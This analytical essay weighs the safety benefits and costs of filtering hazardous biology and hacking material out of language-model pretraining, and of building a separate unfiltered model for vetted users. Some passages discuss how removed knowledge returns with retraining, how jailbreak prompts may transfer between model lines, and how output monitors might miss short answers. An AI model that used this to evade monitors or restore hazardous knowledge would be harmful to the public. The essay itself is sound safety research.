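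The filtered models resisted relearning the removed knowledge through 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens of later training on risky biology text, the most that EleutherAI tried. That is about 0.06% of the 550 billion tokens in the original run. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* treats this as the amount that restores the lost ability, but EleutherAI does not claim a full recovery at that point, so full recovery may take more.

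Anthropic found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers pretrained pairs of models from scratch, with one model in each pair trained on unfiltered data and the other on data without text that a classifier had marked as harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They drew the filtered corpus from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of documents. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the margin above chance fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on general knowledge, prose and code did not fall significantly.

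The two studies differ too much for a strict comparison, but several of the differences would explain the smaller drop. The Anthropic model scored only 8.7 points above chance before filtering, so a filter had little ability to remove. Chen and colleagues also chose a setting that spared ordinary science, while EleutherAI deliberately removed too much. A model that knows ordinary microbiology can still work out some answers about dangerous microbes.

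A classifier's accuracy on a test set can be a misleading guide to how well it filters pretraining data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat Chen and colleagues' much smaller classifier at telling harmful text from harmless text on an artificial test set. But when they used Sonnet to double-check the small classifier's decisions on real pretraining data, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on hazardous questions than the model trained on everything. Chen and colleagues think that real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A developer can therefore learn how well a filter works only by pretraining a pair of models, and at frontier scale that pair costs as much as the duplicate run itself.

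### Damage to ordinary biology

Only half of the tokens in the documents that Rathi and Radford's classifier flagged were medical. EleutherAI's word list was even less precise. EleutherAI also trained a model with a much more lenient filter, which removed a document only if a classifier rated it more likely hazardous than not. That filter removed 0.94% of the documents in the main phase, compared with 8.42% for the word list. By the classifier's ratings, about nine in ten of the documents that the word list removed are probably harmless.

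Filters tend to wrongly remove text from subjects close to the target. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly harmed performance in chemistry and biology. Rathi and Radford compared losses on biology papers and found that token filtering did less damage than document filtering when both reduced medical knowledge equally, but their token-filtered models still scored slightly lower on biology exams. They could compensate for a poor classifier by setting it to remove far more text than necessary, since a large enough model still learns most ordinary subjects from what is left. The more aggressive filters nevertheless lowered performance across subjects.

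A developer can repair some of this damage by choosing what replaces the removed text. EleutherAI replaced what its strong filter removed by repeating some of the remaining text. For its weak filter, it filled the gap in the final phase with documents that contained suspicious words but that the classifier had passed, so the model read about as much science as before. The weakly filtered model scored within a tenth of a point of the unfiltered model on MMLU, while the strongly filtered one scored 1.7 points lower. Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering and pretraining work, has since called the choice of replacement text a subtle but important setting, and has said that extra general biology undid most of the harm to benign knowledge.

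Differences of a point or two are hard to interpret, though. The weakly filtered model also scored 7 points higher than the unfiltered one on predicting the last word of a passage, a test unrelated to pathogens. The replacement text may have been better than the text it replaced, or scores may vary that much between training runs with different data. EleutherAI appears to have trained only one model per setting, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

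Neither EleutherAI nor Rathi and Radford measured how much harmless virology the public model loses, such as how a vaccine works or why flu returns each winter, although damage is most likely there. That loss would matter to a hospital pharmacist who uses the public model. EleutherAI tested benign biology with the high-school and college biology questions in MMLU and found only minor effects, but left out the virology and medical genetics questions because these overlap with the hazardous ones. Rathi and Radford counted virology as part of medicine, so they treated a loss there as a success.

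How far the loss of ability spreads also affects demand for the unfiltered model. If filtering weakens the public model only in the hazardous subject, few people need the unfiltered one. If it also weakens the public model in microbiology and pharmacology, many more scientists will ask for access, which makes the second training run easier to pay for but vetting harder.

### What exams and small models cannot show

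Neither the loss nor the exam scores measure research ability. Loss is an average over the words of a paper, most of which are ordinary prose. A multiple-choice question has a known answer, while a virologist whose cultures keep dying has to guess at causes, pick a cheap experiment, read an ambiguous result and try again. EleutherAI says its test measures factual knowledge, and that dangerous ability may also require interpreting images and using tools. A model could be useless for lab work after losing a third of its exam score, or still be a good assistant to someone with the papers open after losing all of it.

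O'Brien's later reservations concern that last possibility. In autumn 2026 he wrote that he worried the study had made filtering look better than it is, because an attacker can retrain an open model or put the missing information in the prompt. When he worked on the study in 2025, he thought a model with a search tool added little, since a person could run the same searches. He has since watched AI agents run his experiments around the clock, and now thinks he judged filtering by the chatbots available that summer. He thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time, but expects it to stop working as models improve.

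He is concerned with attackers, but his argument applies equally to legitimate users. The filtered models could already use an abstract pasted into the prompt. If a filtered frontier model can also find and understand the literature by itself, a vetted virologist could get much of what she needs from the public model, and a second, unfiltered model would add less than the closed-book scores suggest. How much less is unknown. Finding a paper does not replace years of reading in the field, and a model with no training in the field might not search for the right things.

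The small scale of the experiments is another reason for doubt. A 1.8-billion-parameter model cannot do research in any subject, whether or not its training data was filtered, so it cannot show how filtering affects research ability. EleutherAI used larger models but stopped training once the unfiltered one answered half of the original WMDP-Bio questions correctly. Based on EleutherAI's own FLOP count, training Grok 4 took about 16,000 times as much compute as training each of these models, and over a million times as much as training Rathi and Radford's largest model.

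No developer has published a comparison of two frontier models that differ only in whether all their pretraining data was filtered for hazardous material. The nearest public case is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI introduced in October 2026. The model is in the 3-trillion-parameter class, and Moonshot planned to release its weights. Moonshot removed material on hacking and kept general coding skills. The model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the safety measures scored 90.5%, according to the Indian Express article *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures.

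The result is weaker evidence about hazard filtering than it seems. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed the material from a mid-training corpus and the reinforcement-learning exercises, which would leave whatever the model had already read about hacking in the main pretraining phase. Hacking also draws heavily on ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep, so a small drop was likely. The restricted model still beat its predecessor. Even so, the 9.5-point drop doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, so a security team with the unrestricted version would fail at half as many of these tasks.

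## Can the unfiltered model be made without a full second run?

Most of a duplicate run would go on text that the public model has already read. Branching avoids the repetition.

### Branching and its bill

1. The developer pretrains a base model on the filtered corpus.
2. It copies the weights, which costs almost nothing.
3. It post-trains the original and releases it as the public model.
4. It goes on pretraining the copy, now on the text that the filter removed, mixed with ordinary text so that the copy keeps its general ability.
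5. It post-trains the copy for vetted users.

If a full pretraining run costs 1 and the copy needs a fraction f of a run after the split, the two models together cost 1 + f, compared with 2 for two separate runs. The total is the same whether the developer copies the finished base model or splits the models earlier. In the first case, the base costs 1 and the copy's extra training costs f. In the second, the shared training costs 1 − f and each model then needs f more, so the total is (1 − f) + 2f = 1 + f. A split at the very start has f = 1, which is the same as a duplicate run.

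This is the extra cost for a run the size of Grok 4's pretraining. The number of days is based on 100,000 H100s and the lower end of the price range.

| f | Cost of the pair | Added cost | Added time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.01 runs | $2.5–7 million | half a day |
| 10% | 1.1 runs | $25–67 million | 5 days |
| 50% | 1.5 runs | $125–330 million | 25 days |
| 100% (duplicate run) | 2 runs | $250–670 million | 51 days |

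A branch with f = 10% would have added about 1% to OpenAI's research computing in 2024, compared with 10% for a full second run. A public model and n specialist models together cost 1 + nf runs, so a public model with four specialist models at 10% each would cost 1.4 runs instead of 5. A developer could then afford a separate model for each profession.

The size of f depends mainly on how much text the filter took out. Suppose the removed text is a share s of what a full run reads, and the copy reads all of it once, with r tokens of ordinary text for each removed token. Then

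f = s × (1 + r)

EleutherAI's word list removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase, and its lenient classifier removed 0.94%. If those are also the shares of tokens removed, and the branch mixes four ordinary tokens with each removed one, f is 42% for the word list and about 5% for the classifier. With equal parts, f is 17% and 2%. So a developer that filters broadly to be safe needs a longer branch run. It could restore only the hazardous tenth of what the word list caught, but the harmless nine-tenths includes a lot of ordinary biology that the specialists also want.

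### Why the filtered model has to come first

The reverse order looks just as cheap. A developer could pretrain on everything, give that model to vetted users, and make the public model by training a copy to forget the unwanted subject. Roland and colleagues tested this with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a model to spread its guesses evenly on that subject while keeping its performance elsewhere.

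The first test used two million synthetic children's stories, with topics such as alien encounters standing in for the restricted subjects. Models that had unlearned these topics had a compute ratio of 0.84 on them, where 1 matches a model trained on everything. Brief retraining on a few of the restricted stories raised the ratio to 0.98, compared with a rise from 0.78 to 0.87 for models that had never read those stories. Retraining also undid most of the unlearning in tests on real text and with larger models.

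Adding knowledge to a filtered model avoids this problem, since the developer wants the knowledge to come back. A failure here would also do less harm, because a poor branch leaves some approved laboratories with a mediocre model, while failed unlearning leaves everyone with a dangerous one.

### Branches against separate runs

Roland and colleagues also compared branches with separately trained models most directly. They trained 800-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens of general text and 160 million tokens of specialist text, split equally among virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which they used as a proxy for a company's private code. They wanted five models, one with general knowledge only and four with general knowledge plus one specialty.

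| Method | Training compute | What the developer has to serve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate filtered runs | 5 runs | five models |
| Full branches | 1 run | five models |
| Low-rank adapters | 1 run | one model and four small add-ons |
| Removable modules | 1 run | one model with four small parts |

Training a full branch can change all the weights of the copy. A low-rank adapter leaves the base model frozen and trains a small set of extra parameters, which the developer can attach for one user and leave off for another. Here each adapter had a tenth as many parameters as the feed-forward layers it modified, which hold most of a network's weights.

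Training the base and the four full branches took the compute of 1 run in total, not 1 + 4f, because the researchers shortened the base to make room. Their settings imply that each branch trained on its 40 million specialist tokens plus four times as much general text, for a total of 200 million tokens, or about 1.2% of the run. The four branches together used 5% of the run, and the base used the other 95%.

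Both the adapters and the full branches did about as well as separately filtered models on general text, on the specialty each model was meant to have, and on the specialties it was meant to lack. The researchers then trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping the specialist text at 1% of the general text. At every size, the adapters performed about as well as a separately filtered virology model. The researchers left full branches out of that comparison and trained only one model per method at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters.

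The results on children's stories were less favourable. Full branches scored 0.87 on general stories, against 0.96 for separate runs, but 1.03 against 0.96 on their own specialty. The restricted topics were about 8% of the stories and each branch read two ordinary batches for every specialist one, so the four branches would have used about a quarter of the budget, leaving the base with a quarter less training and bound to be weaker. A developer that used the full 1 + 4f of compute would avoid this, but the result shows that the extra compute for a branch is no longer negligible once specialist text is several per cent of the corpus.

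Performance fell on every specialty when all four adapters were attached at once, so adapters suit a customer who needs one specialty, such as a virologist, better than one who needs all four. Roland and colleagues warn that their test favoured adapters, because there was little specialist text and the models read it only once. An adapter may be too small to hold what a frontier model learns from billions of tokens.

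Their own proposal uses no branches. It adds a small removable module for each restricted subject to every layer of the network. Virology text always updates the virology module but updates the shared weights only half of the time, so most of what the model learns about viruses collects in the module. Switching the module off gives the public version, and since the modules work in any combination, one run yields all sixteen sets of permissions. The method matched separate filtering in the main experiment and handled poor labels much better. When 400-million-parameter models were trained on data of which only half had labels, the modules left a compute ratio of 0.60 on the restricted subjects, while filtering and adapters both left 0.85. That makes the method a serious rival on cost, particularly for a developer that doubts its filter. But the shared weights learn something from the hazardous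 text, so the developer can no longer guarantee that the public model was never trained on it. The researchers also don't know whether the separation survives post-training or frontier scale, expect trouble where a dangerous skill overlaps heavily with a useful one, and acknowledge that developers may not want the added complexity.

### What it cost to put viruses back into a protein model

Protein language models learn from amino acid sequences as chatbots learn from words. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports on ESM-2-type models, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, trained with and without viral proteins. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect, and researchers compared the rankings with laboratory measurements. From the smallest model size to the largest, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196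 for the unfiltered models but only 0.071 for the filtered ones. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 for both.

The researchers then continued training the filtered models on the missing proteins until they matched unfiltered models of the same size. The most expensive case, at 3 billion parameters, took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, which would cost $47 to $79 at $4 an hour.

The published FLOP can be used to calculate f for the recovery. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, pretraining the largest model took about 5.7×10^21 FLOP. Recovery took at most 2.4×10^19, so f was at most about 0.4%. For a run like Grok 4's pretraining, that would be $1–3 million. The same arithmetic gives about 0.1% for the 150-million-parameter model and 0.35% for the 650-million one, so the share seems to grow with size, at least at first. But Rathi and Radford found that the larger of their language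 models needed a smaller share. Nobody knows which trend would hold for a frontier model.

The $80 leaves out the cost of finding and preparing suitable data, but a developer making its own branch would already have the text its hazard filter removed. The recovered models also behaved like unfiltered ones in later training. After further training on laboratory measurements, the two kinds scored within 0.001 of each other on viral proteins and within 0.005 on the rest. The recovery slightly harmed predictions on non-viral proteins. In the 650-million-parameter model, the loss on those proteins rose by 0.011 to 0.026, while the loss on viral proteins fell by roughly 0.4.

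A protein model may still be a poor guide to a language model. Protein databases record which organism a sequence comes from, so the researchers could remove viral proteins cleanly and put back the same set, but text filters are far less exact. The tests were also close to the training task. They mostly measured how well the model predicted viral sequences, and a virologist with a failing experiment needs much more than good predictions. The study used one architecture and one training run per setting, and trained for less than a third as many steps as the original ESM-2 models. Its largest model had a thousandth of the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

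The closest evidence from language models is EleutherAI's retraining of its filtered models, which lasted about 0.06% as long as the original pretraining. That is less than any of the protein models above needed, so the retraining may have stopped too early to show how much a proper branch would recover.

### Is late knowledge as good as early knowledge?

A duplicate run trains the model on virology from the start, mixed in with the other data, while a branch adds virology only at the end. If adding it late makes that knowledge shallower or damages the model's existing knowledge, the branch saves less than it appears to.

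Roland and colleagues expected their adapters to lose general ability and were surprised to find them competitive. They cite Guo, Fu and colleagues (2025), *Efficient Domain Continual pretraining by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, as showing that adding a subject later harms abilities from pretraining, while mixing it in from the start avoids the harm.

The harm that Guo and colleagues measured was mostly temporary. They took a finished 3-billion-parameter model and continued its training on 50 billion tokens of medical text. Its scores on medical exams fell during the first 5 billion tokens, then recovered and passed the starting point. Its common-sense scores also dipped and recovered. Training on medical text alone raised the model's average on the medical tests from 36.2% to 37.4% after 50 billion tokens. A smaller, better chosen medical set, repeated several times and blended with general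 text in the proportions of the original pretraining, raised it to 40.7% after 20 billion. These experiments compare ways of continuing a finished model, so they are better evidence on how to run a branch than on whether a duplicate run would beat it.

They do suggest that a branch can be too short. A 1.1-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on 3 trillion tokens showed the same dip, and 5 billion tokens is less than 0.2% of 3 trillion. A developer that stopped a branch that early, with little ordinary text in the mix, might give its specialists a worse model than the public one.

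*Always Learning, Always Mixing* (2026) describes a method for choosing the mixture as new datasets arrive. Continued training with that method nearly matched full retraining and used up to 66% less compute, while plain continued training caused severe forgetting. The method still needs at least a third of the compute of full retraining, far more than the 1% branches of Roland and colleagues.

For the depth of the knowledge, the best figures come from *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), by a team at DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation and so gains if customers believe in careful mixing. The team trained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens. Some saw only general text and then trained on a specialist set of about 300 million tokens. The others had the same specialist text mixed into pretraining as well, at up to 5% of the tokens, before the same final training. The models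 with early exposure were better in every subject, and the team worked out how much less pretraining they needed to reach the same loss:

| Subject | Saving from early mixing |
| --- | --- |
| Chemistry | 1.40× |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.56× |
| Symbolic music | 1.75× |

These figures also measure the penalty for adding knowledge late. A model that got its chemistry only at the end needed 1.4 times as much pretraining to match one that got it earlier. Adding general text to the final training, as a branch would, did not close that gap. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of 1.4 equals about two and a half months of growth, and 1.75 about four. Document filtering slowed Rathi and Radford's models on medical text by a factor of 30, so on these numbers a branch would recover most of the performance lost to filtering. The comparison is rough, because the models were small and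 the specialist sets tiny.

A developer can split the branch off sooner, giving up some of the saving so that the model sees the removed text earlier. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) tested this with computer code, varying when the code was introduced and its share of the mixture. Starting early with a high share of code gave the largest gains, but a high share did harm when the code came late. Raising the share could not make up for the delay, as 30% code introduced after 84 billion tokens did worse than 10% introduced after 42 billion. A late branch therefore needs a lower share of removed text, which means more ordinary text for each removed token and a larger f. A 1% branch may be too small to allow such a mixture.

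The more serious weakness may appear only after the branch is finished. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, trained models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters in three stages: general pretraining, specialist training, and training on something else. Only one group of models had some of the specialist text in its pretraining data. In a test with symbolic music, both groups were equally good at the end of the specialist stage, but the group with early exposure retained more of its musical ability after the third stage, which was chemistry training. The advantage also appeared when the third stage was instruction tuning, which every branch needs before customers can use it.

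A branch cannot have early exposure to specialist text, because it has to start from the filtered model. It could therefore match an unfiltered model when first tested, then lose some of its virology knowledge during post-training. Feng and colleagues found that replay (mixing earlier data into the specialist stage) and dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) reduced later forgetting. Developers can use both in a branch. They can also keep some specialist text in the instruction tuning, though that adds to the cost of post-training.

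I think models learn material somewhat less well late in training than early, by a margin that looks like months of frontier progress. The loss in post-training worries me more. The evidence comes from models of at most a few billion parameters. Still, a branch of 10% to 50% with plenty of ordinary text seems much better value than a duplicate run, unless the specialists need the last few per cent of ability and someone will pay several hundred million dollars for it.

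### A smaller unfiltered model

The developer could instead train a small second model from scratch on the unfiltered data. If this run uses a share q of the public run's compute, the two runs together use 1 + q times as much compute as the public run alone, which is the same form as the total for a branch.

If document filtering causes a 30-fold compute slowdown, a small unfiltered model with q above 1/30 should beat the public model on the filtered subject. If token filtering causes a slowdown of about 7,000-fold, almost any unfiltered model would. The next table shows the calculations, which use the rule that compute grows with the square of a model's size and Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold growth a year. The last two columns give the small model's medical ability in compute terms, as a multiple of the public model's.

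| q | Size against the public model | General ability behind by | Medical text, document filter | Medical text, token filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 32% | 1.4 years | 3× | 700× |
| 3.3% | 18% | 2.1 years | level | 230× |
| 1% | 10% | 2.9 years | 0.3× | 70× |

The medical columns use slowdowns from models with under 2 billion parameters, which may not hold at the frontier. Filtering only the hazardous part of biology would also probably cause a smaller slowdown than filtering all of medicine, which would make the small model look worse.

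The main problem is in the general column. A q = 10% model has been trained on the right virology papers, but it reasons, writes code and checks statistics like a model from almost a year and a half ago. A virologist would go back to the public model for everything except virology, and perhaps for some virology too. A branch with f = 10% costs the same and starts with all of the public model's general ability.

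The small model can outperform the larger one only where late training teaches the material very poorly. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* compared a 1-billion-parameter model trained on specialist text from the start with a 3-billion-parameter model that got it only at the end. The small model did better on proofs. It closed 81% of the gap between the two sizes on music, but only 23% on chemistry. The paper's explanation is that early exposure helps most with text unlike the ordinary web, such as formal proofs, and that chemistry papers are closer to ordinary web text. Papers on viruses probably resemble chemistry papers more than formal proofs, so the larger model with late training looks like the better choice for biosecurity.

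A small model is cheaper to run, which could offset a higher training cost for a busy service. In the DatologyAI example, training the 1-billion-parameter model cost more than adapting the 3-billion-parameter one, but its lower running cost made up the difference after about a trillion tokens. The larger model was adapted from an off-the-shelf base that someone else had paid for, and the developer of a public line likewise has a base that is already paid for.

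## What has to be done twice after pretraining?

A duplicate run, a branch and a smaller run all produce an unfiltered base model, which still needs the post-training the public model went through. Part of that work produces data and software, which the developer can reuse for free. The rest is computation on one set of weights, so the developer has to pay for it again.

### From instruction tuning to release tests

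In his 2026 Cornell University talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Nathan Lambert describes post-training as a process of many rounds. In each round the current model writes new answers, an automatic judge scores them, and training moves the model towards the better ones. Safety training works the same way on different data.

Instruction tuning is the cheapest stage to repeat. The example conversations are plain text, so they can be used to train any model. A million conversations of 1,000 tokens, read three times, come to 3 billion tokens, or 0.03% of a ten-trillion-token corpus. The training settings seem to carry over too, since Rathi and Radford gave their filtered and unfiltered models the same chat training. But the public model's examples won't include good answers on the filtered subject, so the developer has to pay virologists to write some.

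In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a reward model to predict their preferences. The developer can reuse these comparisons for the second model, but that model has to generate its own answers for the reward model to score. The developer may also need to replace the reward model. A reward model built from the filtered base model has no more knowledge of virology than the public model, so it may score a fluent but wrong protocol above a terse but correct one.

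Reinforcement learning needs environments, which are simulated workplaces with a task and an automatic check on the result, and these take a lot of labour to build. Chetan Rane of Scale AI, which sells training data and environments, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that over half of the company's training work now involves reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. To teach a model to use banking websites, trainers have to build user flows for nearly every step it might take. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* says developers can't just use the real sites because a shop would detect and block a thousand agents trying the same checkout, so people have to build copies of the common applications by hand.

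Once a developer has built the environments and graders for reinforcement learning, it can use them for both models. This saves most of the labour but none of the computing, because each model has to learn from its own attempts. The results will also differ. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built its Composer 2 model by continuing to pretrain an open model, Kimi K2.5, on a mixture heavy in code, and then applying reinforcement learning. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that a lower pretraining loss led to better results from the reinforcement learning. If that holds for other subjects, an unfiltered model will gain more than a filtered one from the same virology exercises, and the domain gap will widen during post-training.

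For testing, the developer can also reuse question sets, attack prompts and automatic graders, but it has to run them again and pay expert testers for more of their time. Some tests also change purpose. Tests of hazardous knowledge should show that the public model has little of it. The specialist model will have that knowledge by design, so its testers have to find out whether its refusals and the monitoring around it hold up. OpenAI published no scores outside biology for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, but it could at least point out that the model came from GPT-5.5. The developer of a separately pretrained model could not give that reason for omitting scores.

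### The bill for a second line

If post-training costs a share p of pretraining, a full second line adds the cost of 1 + p pretraining runs. A branch that needs a fraction f of a pretraining run adds f + p.

To estimate p, it helps to know what reinforcement learning costs per token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts it for a common method in which the model answers each question several times and learns from comparing the attempts. Generating a token takes one forward pass through the network. Scoring it with a frozen reference copy takes another. Learning from it costs as much as a token of pretraining, about 6 FLOP per parameter. A forward pass alone costs about 2, so each generated token costs 2 + 2 + 6 = 10 FLOP per parameter, and

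p = (10 × tokens generated) ÷ (6 × tokens read in pretraining)

By this count, p reaches 1 when the model has generated 60% as many tokens as it read in pretraining. Measured in money, p reaches 1 sooner, because chips run less efficiently during reinforcement learning. If they run at a third of their pretraining speed, a figure between those implied by the two sets of assumptions in Denain and Wu, p is 0.1 when the model has generated 2% as many tokens as it read, and 1 when it has generated 20% as many.

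Until recently, p was very small. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports Epoch AI's 2025 estimates that reasoning training typically took 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP, while the largest complete run, Grok 3, took over 10^26. That puts p at around 1% or less, although the figures come from different models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also reports that reinforcement learning was a small part of the training cost of OpenAI's o1 and o3.

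It grew quickly after that. xAI states that it used a cluster of 200,000 GPUs to run Grok 4's reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale", which suggests a p near 1, though the phrase is loose. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the company scaled reinforcement learning twentyfold on an unchanged pretrained model, and that post-training used more compute than pretraining had. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor attributes 85% of the compute to "additional training and RL". That would make p at most 5.7 (85 ÷ 15), since the additional training probably includes some continued pretraining. Cursor also starts from open models, which probably cost much less to pretrain than a frontier flagship, so a high p is easier to reach.

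The table uses the earlier estimate of $250–670 million for a pretraining run like Grok 4's, and a branch with f = 10%.

| p | Duplicate run plus post-training | Branch plus post-training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.1 runs, $275–740 million | 0.2 runs, $50–130 million |
| 1 | 2 runs, $0.5–1.3 billion | 1.1 runs, $275–740 million |
| 5.7 | 6.7 runs, $1.7–4.5 billion | 5.8 runs, $1.5–3.9 billion |

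The branch costs 18% as much as the duplicate line at p = 0.1, 55% at p = 1, and 87% at p = 5.7. The more a developer spends on reinforcement learning, the smaller the share it saves by avoiding a second pretraining run. It also pays for post-training again with each release. If a developer released three models from one base, as SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI did, and each round of post-training cost as much as pretraining, the second line would add four runs, three of them for post-training.

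How far p will rise is disputed. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, calculates from OpenAI's published charts that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. He thinks the recent increases were possible only because developers started from a very low base, and that further ones will soon be impractical. Epoch AI replies that his estimate rests on a few points read off charts with no numbers on one axis, and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1. p would not fall back to 1% under either argument. A developer budgeting for a second line today would do better to assume p = 1 than p = 0.1.

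The unfiltered model also needs its own post-training. OpenAI has published the pretraining losses of its models, though it admits that it measured them on a small amount of text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that these losses changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, and concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. Pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3, but an unfiltered base model without the matching post-training could still be years behind the public model in practical use.

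### Copying the changes in the weights

A developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the public model's reinforcement learning would like to copy the result across. It could try subtraction:

specialist model = specialist base + (finished public model − public base)

The part in brackets is the total change that post-training made to the public model's weights. Researchers call it a task vector, or a chat vector if the training taught the model to hold a conversation. Calculating it takes almost no computing.

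This fails between two separately pretrained models because units in the same position have different functions. In the 800-million-parameter models of Roland and colleagues, the main feed-forward block in each layer has 6,400 units. If two units swap places and keep all their connections, the model's output stays exactly the same, so pretraining favours no particular order and every run ends up with its own. Suppose unit 12 responds to French in the public model and to computer code in the specialist model. A change that improved the public model's French would damage the specialist model's code. Sorting the units into matching order would fix only part of the problem, because models spread most concepts over many units and each run spreads them differently.

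Weight positions still match between models that share a base. In the best-known test of a chat vector, researchers subtracted the weights of Llama 2, Meta's open model, from those of its chat version, then added the difference to a copy of Llama 2 that had been further pretrained on Chinese text. The copy got better at following instructions and avoiding harmful answers in Chinese. A branch is built the same way, but with further pretraining on virology instead of Chinese. If the method worked at frontier scale, the branch would cost little more than f instead of f + p.

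It may not work so well. The vector fits the weights from which the public model's post-training started, so it should fit a branch less well the further the branch has moved from them, and a 50% branch moves further than a 1% one. Llama 2's chat training was also a small adjustment compared with reinforcement learning on the scale of pretraining. The vector contains everything that post-training taught, including the public model's refusals. To leave those out, a developer would have to save a copy of the weights from before the safety training and calculate the vector from that.

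### Imitating the finished public model

Distillation trains one model on another's output. It works between any two models because only text passes between them. Epoch AI describes the usual form, in which developers train small, cheap models on a frontier model's written-out reasoning. Here the finished public model would be the teacher and the unfiltered model the student.

The saving could be large. Suppose the developer keeps only successful attempts from the public model's reinforcement learning, amounting to a tenth of the tokens it generated. Training the specialist model on them takes 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 FLOP per parameter for each token originally generated, compared with 10 to generate a new token and learn from it. That is 6% of the compute, and perhaps 2% of the money, because ordinary training uses the chips more fully. A p of 1 would fall to between 0.02 and 0.06.

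The student may not be as good, though. Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest, so a developer would probably have to follow distillation with some reinforcement learning on the specialist model itself.

A model trained to imitate another may also copy its gaps. Rathi and Radford cite Lee and colleagues, who pretrained a new model to imitate one that had gone through unlearning. The new model performed like one trained only on harmless data. If the developer trains the unfiltered model to imitate the public one, it therefore has to leave virology out of the imitation data, or the unfiltered model will practise the vague answers of a model that was never trained on virology. Using the unfiltered model to teach the public one is more dangerous, because it could put back what the filter removed.

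A model's style may also transfer to models trained on its outputs. Denain and Wu report Anthropic's claim that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on them. They also mention Andon Labs' finding that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but they put little weight on it because GLM-5 could have learned this from AI-written text on the web.

A shared base also affects what one model picks up from another's outputs. Researchers gave a model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the lists. The second model came to prefer owls too, though the lists never mentioned them. The effect largely disappeared when the two had different base models. A branch trained on the public model's outputs could therefore pick up habits that nobody can see in the training text, while a separately pretrained model would mostly pick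 up what the text contains.

### How the two lines drift apart

Unless the developer relies heavily on training one model to imitate the other, the two will behave differently even where they are equally able. They are trained on different text, and each learns from its own attempts, which may be scored by different graders. A laboratory that has spent months adjusting its prompts to the public model may get longer answers from the specialist one, or answers in a format that its software can't read. A prompt that gets past one model's refusals may fail on the other, so fixing a weakness in one is little evidence that the other is safe, and testers have to look for weaknesses in both.

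Monitoring doesn't fully transfer to the unfiltered model either. Rathi and Radford expect a capable filtered model to need a lot of reasoning to work out a task in the subject removed from its training data, which would give output classifiers more text to analyze. An unfiltered model could answer the same question from memory in two sentences, and a monitor calibrated on the public model might miss that short answer.

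There are few measurements of drift between separately trained twins. EleutherAI's 7-point gap on an unrelated test may be due to chance. Rathi and Radford give more detail on errors, describing quite different ways their filtered models went wrong on medicine. Some models repeated themselves; for example, one called bone cysts a type of bacteria and then kept listing bacteria. Others wrote fluent but false answers, such as that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. Software that detects gibberish would catch the repetition but miss the fluent errors.

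### Refusing what a model has never read

Rathi and Radford's best measurement is of refusals. They took their 1.8-billion-parameter models, already trained to chat, and trained them to refuse common health questions in one sentence while answering ordinary requests normally. Another language model then counted refusals on questions left out of this training. They repeated the refusal training with three random seeds, but did not repeat the pretraining.

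| Pretraining data | Refusals on health questions | Refusals on ordinary requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical tokens removed | about twice the unfiltered rate | no notable increase |
| Medical tokens read but not learned (loss masking) | slightly below the unfiltered rate | no notable increase |
| Medical documents dropped | only slightly above its rate on ordinary requests | nearly as many as on health questions |

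Depending on how the developers had filtered the pretraining data, the same refusal training produced either a model that refused about the right things or one that refused harmless requests almost as readily as medical ones. A developer can't assume that safety training adjusted on one model line will have the same effect on the other.

Earlier work had suggested that filtering would make refusals harder to teach. Rathi and Radford cite studies of toxic language by Longpre and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Maini and colleagues, in which models trained on less toxic text were worse at recognising it and harder to train to respond well to it. It seems reasonable that a model must be able to recognise something in order to refuse it.

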